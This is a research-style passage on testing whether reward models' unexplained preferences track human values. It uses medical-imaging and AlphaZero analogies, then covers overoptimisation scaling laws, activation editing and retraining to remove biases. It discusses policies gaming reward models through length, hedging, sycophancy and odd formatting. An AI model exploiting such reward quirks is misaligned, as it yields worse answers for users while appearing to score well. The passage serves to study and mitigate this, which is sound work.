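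Whatever these patterns are, they can be both useful and unreliable. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random relabelling experiment on five kinds of medical image. On one set of tissue images, a network trained only on non-robust features reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Training networks to resist small alterations, which discourages the use of such features, lowered accuracy on the tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%. But when they degraded the test images with noise, blur and similar changes, the resistant network was more accurate, at 45.8% against 24.9% for the ordinary one.

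The changes were artificial and the images were very small, so the size of the effect may differ in hospitals. A similar trade-off applies to reward models when reinforcement learning changes the text they score, as in the earlier example of padded answers.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

Medical images allow a simpler check, because the patient's record contains facts that no one can read off the image. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on photographs of new patients from each of two separate sources.

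To find out what the network was using, the researchers trained smaller networks that produce maps highlighting the parts of an image they rely on. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each prediction without knowing what was being predicted. For sex, they agreed that the optic disc was highlighted in 78% of the maps and the blood vessels in 71%, but they also noted non-specific highlighting in half of them. The network that reached 0.97 was stronger than the ones that produced the maps, and it may have used something else. Even a correct map shows only a location, so it doesn't explain how the optic disc differs between men and women.

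In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in a letter about *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that no one had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then trained another network on 175,825 photographs. According to a review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network's AUC was 0.93, and its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The most important region for this network was the fovea, at the centre of vision, rather than the optic disc. The evidence that networks can predict sex from these photographs is therefore stronger than the evidence about which part of the eye they use.

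Another group predicted sex from measurements that eye doctors already had names for. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a simple statistical model based on such measurements had reached an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. Women's photographs had higher green and blue intensities, and their eyes had a more oval optic disc and one artery that ran closer to the fovea. The model's AUC was 0.279 better than guessing, about 60% of the original network's improvement of 0.47. The comparison is rough because the people and photographs differed, and the network may not use the same measurements. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

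This is an encouraging precedent for an unexplained preference. People could check the prediction from the start, and they could later describe part of the difference between men's and women's eyes. It would have been wrong to dismiss the signal because the first maps were vague.

### Race from X-rays

Researchers have had less success explaining a signal in X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell this from an image. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including in tests on images from hospitals not used in training.

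The researchers then tested the explanations they could think of:

| Possible cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age, without the mammogram | 0.61 (0.81 with the mammogram) |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 or less |
| A combination | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body build | 0.65 or less |
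| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Visible disease | Use only X-rays on which doctors found nothing | 0.91 to 0.95 |

The researchers also tested parts of the image, and in most cases one-ninth of the X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. When they filtered out everything but fine texture, the radiologists among them could not tell that the image was an X-ray, but the network still predicted race well. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of machine also succeeded, so differences in equipment are an unlikely explanation.

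Disease may matter more than the other tests suggest, because a network trained on data in which the groups had the same distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing data this way usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set could also have lowered the AUC. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of known features could explain part of the performance, but they could not isolate the cue.

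Other researchers have put more weight on such combinations. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict age, race and sex from more than 500,000 heart ultrasound videos and varied the confounders, which are other differences between the groups. They concluded that the networks' predictions depended on these confounders. A reward model might likewise predict people's choices through several familiar attributes, each too weak to pass a test alone.

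The X-ray case is the clearest example of a signal that certainly exists but that researchers tried and failed to describe. The AUC shows that the images contain information about patients' self-described race, but a doctor who uses the network for diagnosis may not want it to use that information. Gichoya and colleagues worry that using it could worsen racial disparities in care. Similarly, a reward model could detect from the writing which kind of person a response would please, and developers might still decide that the model should ignore this.

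### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In chess, researchers can test a pattern that a model has found by teaching it to people, which the medical studies did not do. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and plays better than any person. Its strength shows that it has learned something about chess, but not whether people could learn it too.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that seem to go beyond what human players know. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that exemplify each concept, and all four got better at solving such positions. The researchers conclude that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is new to people but that people can learn it.

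Four players are enough to show that such learning can happen, but too few to show how often it does. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would have improved one time in 16. Players may also improve just from practising with unusual positions. To separate the effect of learning a concept from that of practice, researchers could give one group positions that share a concept and another group equally difficult positions that do not, then test both groups on new positions.

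The groups would have to be larger. If players' gains have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the groups' average gains is about 14 points with four players in each group and about 6 points with 20. With four, only a very large effect would stand out. Few grandmasters are that strong, but researchers could recruit hundreds of ordinary readers for a similar study of a reward model.

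A teaching test also needs a standard for correct answers. If players score a point whenever they choose AlphaZero's move, their improvement shows that they have learned to predict AlphaZero. Learning to predict AlphaZero counts as learning about chess because AlphaZero's moves win games.

### Adapting the tests to a reward model

Researchers could adapt the relabelling experiment to test an unexplained preference without describing it. They would choose pairs of responses that are similar in length, accuracy, tone and every other attribute the search has covered, but that get clearly different scores from the reward model. They would then label the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner, train a new reward model on these labels alone, using a different base model, and test it on human choices that neither reward model has seen.

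If the preference is unrelated to what people choose, the new model should be right about half the time. Suppose it is right on 56% of 2,000 choices. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. But Wallace's result is a reason for caution, since a model's labels can pass on much of what it has learned. If the pairs differ slightly in some familiar attribute, such as relevance, the new model may have learned that attribute instead. A control model trained on labels from the familiar attributes alone would show how much of the accuracy they can explain.

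Under a stricter version of the fixed rule, the researcher would use only pairs in which the response with more of the unexplained property is plainly worse in familiar ways, and would label that response the winner. A new model trained on these labels would predict human choices worse than chance if it learned only the familiar attributes. If it predicts them better than chance, the unexplained property must have contributed. If it predicts them worse than chance, the property may still carry some information, but not enough to outweigh the misleading labels.

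Nakkiran's method can also help identify preferences that don't track real features. Researchers can search for edits that raise one reward model's score but leave the scores of several others unchanged, then train a new model on those edits. If many such edits exist and the new model learns nothing from them about human choices, they exploit a fault in the original reward model. Their failure to affect other reward models already suggests this, but training a new model adds a check against what people choose.

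As in chess, people would learn from examples. They would see pairs of responses, along with which response the reward model scored higher, and then try to predict which it would score higher in new pairs. People who predict correctly have probably picked up something that the examples share. Some of them might be able to say what it is, which would explain the preference. Failure would be weaker evidence that the examples share nothing real, since radiologists cannot see race in X-rays that contain plenty of information about it.

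Even if people learn to recognise a preference, that would not show it is worth keeping. People could easily learn that Skywork-V2-8B favours triple spaces in answers about politics. Someone would still have to ask whether people endorse the pattern, preferably people who have not been taught it. Lessons can change what readers like, although they cannot change which chess moves win. A rater who has spent an hour learning to spot a style may come to prefer it.

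### When human judgement is what is in dispute

A patient's recorded sex does not depend on what a network predicts from a retinal image, and the result of a chess game does not depend on what the players think of the moves. When a reward model and its raters disagree, either could be wrong. The raters may have missed an error that the reward model detected, or the reward model may have given a high score for a confident tone that did not mislead the raters. The rate at which they agree does not show which of these happened.

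The X-ray study suggests that a human judgement can still serve as a standard. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social construct, and their only record of it was patients' own reports. Those reports were good enough because they did not depend on how the patients' X-rays looked. For a reward model, the equivalent is a judgement that the suspected cue could not have influenced. There are three practical ways to get closer to such a judgement.

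Expert panels can judge content that ordinary raters cannot. If five experts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the same confident tone misleads all five, the majority is no better than one expert. To prevent this, a researcher could give the panel a plain list of each response's claims instead of the original text. This works for testing a suspected preference for accuracy but not a preference for style, because the list removes the style. Experts may also want different things from an answer than its readers do.

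Delayed outcomes depend less on first impressions. Someone could record whether advice worked, or whether a user had to ask the same question again the next day. Poplin and colleagues used a delayed outcome when they tried to predict heart attacks and similar events over the next five years from retinal photographs. The network's AUC was 0.70, so the photographs did contain information about future illness. A standard risk calculator had an AUC of 0.72, and adding the network's prediction left it at 0.72, so there was no sign that the photographs added to what doctors could already measure. Only 105 patients in that test had such an event, too few to rule out a small improvement.

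An unexplained preference needs the same comparison. If it predicts which advice works only because it correlates with length and relevance, it adds nothing to a reward model that already accounts for them. The researcher should also randomly assign each user one of two responses. Otherwise, a style of answer might seem to work better only because it is used more often for easy questions, which turn out well for other reasons.

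**Checkable tasks** come closest to the medical cases because a program can check the answers, either by running code or, as in the test proposed for "roughly", by comparing an answer's figures with the correct ones. But the effect of triple spaces on Skywork-V2-8B's score changed direction between topics, so a preference that predicts correct code may not help in judging a letter of condolence.

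People's considered judgement is the standard for qualities such as the kindness of a condolence letter, because no program or later event can show whether the letter is kind. Researchers can improve that judgement by giving raters more time, correcting their factual mistakes and hiding irrelevant cues. If well-informed raters still disagree, better measurement may not resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide whose preferences the reward model should follow.

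## Amplifying or removing the preference and measuring the result

A researcher can also change how much an unexplained preference counts towards the score, and then ask people to rate the responses that result. This requires a number h(x,y) for how strongly a response has the property in question, such as the activation of an internal feature, but no description of the property. The changed reward is

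r_w(x,y) = r(x,y) + w·h(x,y).

If the reward model gives 0.8 points for each unit of h, setting w to −0.8 removes the preference and setting it to 0.8 doubles it.

### What each account predicts

If the property is value-relevant, doubling the preference should improve people's ratings, at least over some range. For example, admitting uncertainty once may improve an answer, but doing so in every sentence makes it tiresome. Removing the preference should make the reward model worse at predicting new human choices.

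If the preference responds to a surface cue or is brute, doubling it should raise the score without improving the ratings, and removing it should do little harm. For a surface cue, this holds only once the cue no longer correlates with quality. Longer answers, for example, usually contain more useful detail, so rewarding length may improve a policy's answers at first, and a reward model that ignores length may predict ordinary choices less well.

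| Account | Preference amplified | Preference removed, ordinary responses | Preference removed, responses where the property no longer goes with other merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant property | Ratings rise over some range | Prediction gets worse | Prediction gets worse |
| Surface cue | Ratings may rise at first, then stall or fall | Prediction gets worse | Little change, or an improvement |
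| Brute preference | Ratings stay flat or fall | Little change | Little change |

The last column most clearly separates values from surface cues. Edited responses can supply its data if the edits change little else.

### How ratings rise and fall under optimisation

Optimising hard against a reward model can make responses worse even if nobody has changed any particular preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

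They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases, they measured how far the result had moved from the original policy by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. The gold score, relative to the start, followed

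R = d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n,

R = d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data, and differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The table uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
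| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing among 60,000 candidates gives about the same result as choosing among four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000.

They also considered what would happen if the proxy were simply the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gain in the gold score is the gain in the proxy score multiplied by

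Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With a variance of 3 for the gold score and 1 for the noise, a gain of 4 on the proxy would bring a gain of 3 on the gold score. The gold score would rise less than the proxy but would never decline. A preference for something that people don't care about and that is unrelated to quality would behave like this noise, wasting some of the optimisation without making the responses worse. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation, such as noise with a different distribution or a preference for something harmful.

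*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these measurements to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length changed the relationship between divergence and win rate but did not reduce the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

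The effect of the amount of training data was unclear until *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, as √(log M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55 over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

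Their theory explains why more optimisation eventually stops helping. It treats the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a share p might suit a given prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. The gain over the original policy is then at most

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

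where K is the KL divergence the policy may use. With M = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the limit stops rising once K reaches about 5.3. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so these numbers are only a guide. Aouad and colleagues also left human preferences and policy training to future work. For a test of one preference, their result is a reason to compare policies after modest optimisation, before errors elsewhere in the reward model dominate the ratings.

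### Finding the preference at fault

The reward model's score combines all of its preferences, so a fall in ratings during training doesn't show which preference is responsible. The policy may have begun to flatter users, invent details and use an odd phrase at the same time. The phrase could become more common as ratings fall without contributing to the fall.

To find out, a researcher would train two sets of policies, one with the original reward and one with the preference removed, and keep everything else the same. Each set needs several runs with different random seeds. A third set with the preference amplified would show whether the effect grows. The comparison needs some further precautions:

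- Removing a preference changes the spread of the scores, and doubling a reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for drift. The researcher should therefore compare policies at the same KL divergence, or rescale the rewards.
- A control set should lose some other component of the score of similar size, in case any change to the reward has the same effect.
- People should compare the policies' responses without knowing which policy wrote them. The researcher should also measure how often the odd property appears, along with length, expressed confidence and flattery.

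The preference was harmful in that setting if people prefer responses from the policies trained without it, and helpful if they prefer responses from the policies trained with it. A helpful preference could reflect either a property that people value or one that correlated with something they value.

Lamparth and colleagues ran such a comparison for the length penalty described in the opening section. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model from the Skywork-V2 family, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. They used four random seeds for each penalty.

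| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or open-ended accuracy either, so the penalty caused the damage. Comparing the final policy with the original could not have shown that the penalty was the cause.

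The experiment is less clear as a test of removing a preference. The penalty was a fixed amount, not an estimate of how much the reward model favoured length. This reward model may already have penalised wordy answers, as several newer ones do. If so, the penalty strengthened a preference for brevity instead of cancelling one for length. Shorter answers might also have directly caused the drop in accuracy, and the rise in confidence might be a separate effect.

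### Removing a direction from the activations

A length penalty works because tokens are easy to count. For preferences that are harder to measure, Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's activations. They tested three Skywork-V2 models, one model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa. They found sycophancy and sensitivity to the order of answers, in addition to the problems with length, expressions of uncertainty and writing style described earlier.

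To find a direction for hedging, they wrote pairs of answers with the same content, one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the other stating the answer directly. They recorded the activations at the last layer for each answer, averaged them within each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one. If this direction is p and a new response has activations v, the corrected activations are

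v′ = v − (p·v)·p.

As an invented example, let v = (3, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8), so p·v = 2.6 and v′ = (1.44, −1.08). If the reward model scores a response by halving the first number and subtracting the second, the score rises from 0.5 for v to 1.8 for v′. The hedging direction had lowered the score by 1.3 points.

Before the correction, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. The correction reduced this penalty in all five models. After it, the models also preferred the direct version on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version where they had ranked them wrongly. The general preference for confidence had apparently hidden useful information about when confidence was justified.

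To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues compared correct solutions of about 171 words with versions expanded to about 477 words. After they removed the length direction, the reward models chose the short and long versions over a wrong answer at more similar rates. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, did not fall significantly after the corrections. Sycophancy and sensitivity to writing style were hard to remove, perhaps because no single direction captures them.

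General accuracy fell only slightly, as we would expect if these preferences responded to surface cues. But if few of the benchmark's pairs differ in hedging, removing the hedging direction would lower accuracy only slightly no matter how much people value hedging.

The same method could work for a property that nobody has named, if the researcher can sort responses by it without using the score. The difference between the average activations of high-scoring and low-scoring responses would reflect everything the reward model rewards, so removing that direction would also damage its good preferences. Sorting responses with similar scores by an internal feature avoids this problem.

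### Training a preference away

The edited responses that *RewardExplainer* uses to test explanations can also serve as training data. *RewardExplainer* derived six behaviours, such as padding, from RM-Mistral-7B's scores. It then had GPT-4o add one of them to the rejected response in ordinary human comparisons, leaving the chosen response unchanged. Further training on these pairs should teach a reward model that the behaviour does not make a worse response better.

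For comparison, they gave each reward model the same amount of general preference data. The table shows scores before further training, after general training and after targeted training, in that order. The first two benchmarks measure resistance to misleading features, and JudgeBench measures general ability.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
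| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

For RM-Mistral-7B, targeted training raised the RewardHackBench score by 8.5 points, but the control, general training alone, raised it by 6.0. The targeted data made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, except for the Skywork model, which improved by less than one point with either kind of data. The models' general ability changed little.

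The results do not show whether each of the six behaviours deserved removal. Before training began, the researchers chose behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality. One example adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, which is a fault if nothing supports the figures but could be valuable if they are accurate. The added behaviour always appears in the rejected response, so the reward model could learn to penalise it even when it is useful. A researcher could check this by removing one behaviour at a time and testing each reward model on responses in which that behaviour is justified.

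### Why a fixed set of responses cannot certify a removal

Scores on benchmarks such as these come from a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution by Lamparth and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can reliably show whether removing a preference worked. They classify the possible results by what happens to the policy after training. In their classification, a feature is spurious if it does not itself affect the true reward.

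| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Does not change | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof uses a simple world in which each response consists of three numbers, labeled here for illustration as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the reward model adds up all three, and the mitigation removes length. In the audit set, the three numbers vary independently.

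Training with a penalty of strength β multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the original policy's responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward multiplies the three numbers by the weights c, the trained policy's average response is Σc/β. Removing length changes c from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). The averages therefore change as follows:

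change in confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β,

change in quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β.

Four original policies that differ only in these covariances then lead to four different results. The table takes β = 1.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
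| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit does not use the original policy. The audit responses, their features, their true rewards and both versions of the reward model are the same in all four cases, so any score computed from them is the same too, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every audit response.

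Confidence falls in the harmful case. This is an odd kind of substitute bias, but the definition includes changes in either direction. Reversing the sign of the covariance would make confidence rise without affecting the rest of the proof.

The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that rewards and features are bounded (so the normal distributions are cut off at a large distance), and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. It also depends on the audit responses coming from a different distribution than the original policy's. If the two distributions match and β is known, an evaluator can reweight the audit responses to estimate what the trained policy would do, although this works badly if the trained policy favours responses that were rare in the audit. The theorem shows that audit scores can fail completely, but not how often they mislead in practice.

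Measuring the trained policies' responses solves the problem because the classification depends only on averages over those responses. An evaluator who knows the true reward and every spurious feature can read the result from the table of outcomes. In practice, human ratings have to stand in for the true reward, and the list of spurious features is never complete. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two different original policies, using best-of-n or a short training run, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Passing such a test rules out substitution only among the measured features.

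They also found that an existing correction for length gave different results when measured across all prompts than within each prompt. On one set of prompts, it lowered the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the responses. But a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger correlation than before the correction. Fein and colleagues' method did better in a similar test, improving results for four of the five reward models; three of that group also worked on the theorem. None of the 30 published works on mitigation that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a preference had been removed.

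In the overcorrection case, length itself has no value, but removing the preference for it lowers quality because the original policy's longer responses happened to be better. A researcher who saw ratings fall after removing an unexplained preference might therefore wrongly conclude that people value the preferred property.

If ratings fall when the preference is fully removed, removing only part of it can help to explain why. If removing half of it improves the ratings, the full removal may have gone too far. If every partial removal lowers them, the preference probably carried useful information, but this also happens with overcorrection. Repeating the test with an original policy whose responses show no link between the property and quality would help separate the two explanations. If the ratings still fall with that policy, the loss is much better evidence that people value the property.

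### When the policy never shows the preference

None of these comparisons is informative if the policy never writes responses whose scores the preference changes. Policies trained with and without the preference would then receive the same ratings, just as they would if people didn't care about the property.

Reinforcement learning can fail to amplify a reward model's preference if the policy rarely produces the preferred feature. Suppose a policy puts three spaces between words in one response in a million, and that doing so adds 1.2 points to the score, about what Wang and colleagues measured on political topics. At the exact optimum with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of such a response by e^12, or about 163,000, so roughly 14% of the policy's responses would have triple spaces. But reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes, and a run with 100,000 responses has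 less than a 10% chance of including one with triple spaces. Training would therefore probably not produce the predicted increase.

The researcher should therefore count how often the property appears in each policy's responses before interpreting the ratings. If it almost never appears in any policy's responses, the preference had little effect in that training run, and the ratings don't show whether people would value the property.

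One remedy is to train the original policy briefly on examples of the property, so that it appears in perhaps 5% of responses, and then repeat the comparison. The ratings would show the effect of the preference once a policy has learned to produce the property, but not how likely an ordinary policy is to learn it. That likelihood may change with a longer training run, different prompts or a different base model.
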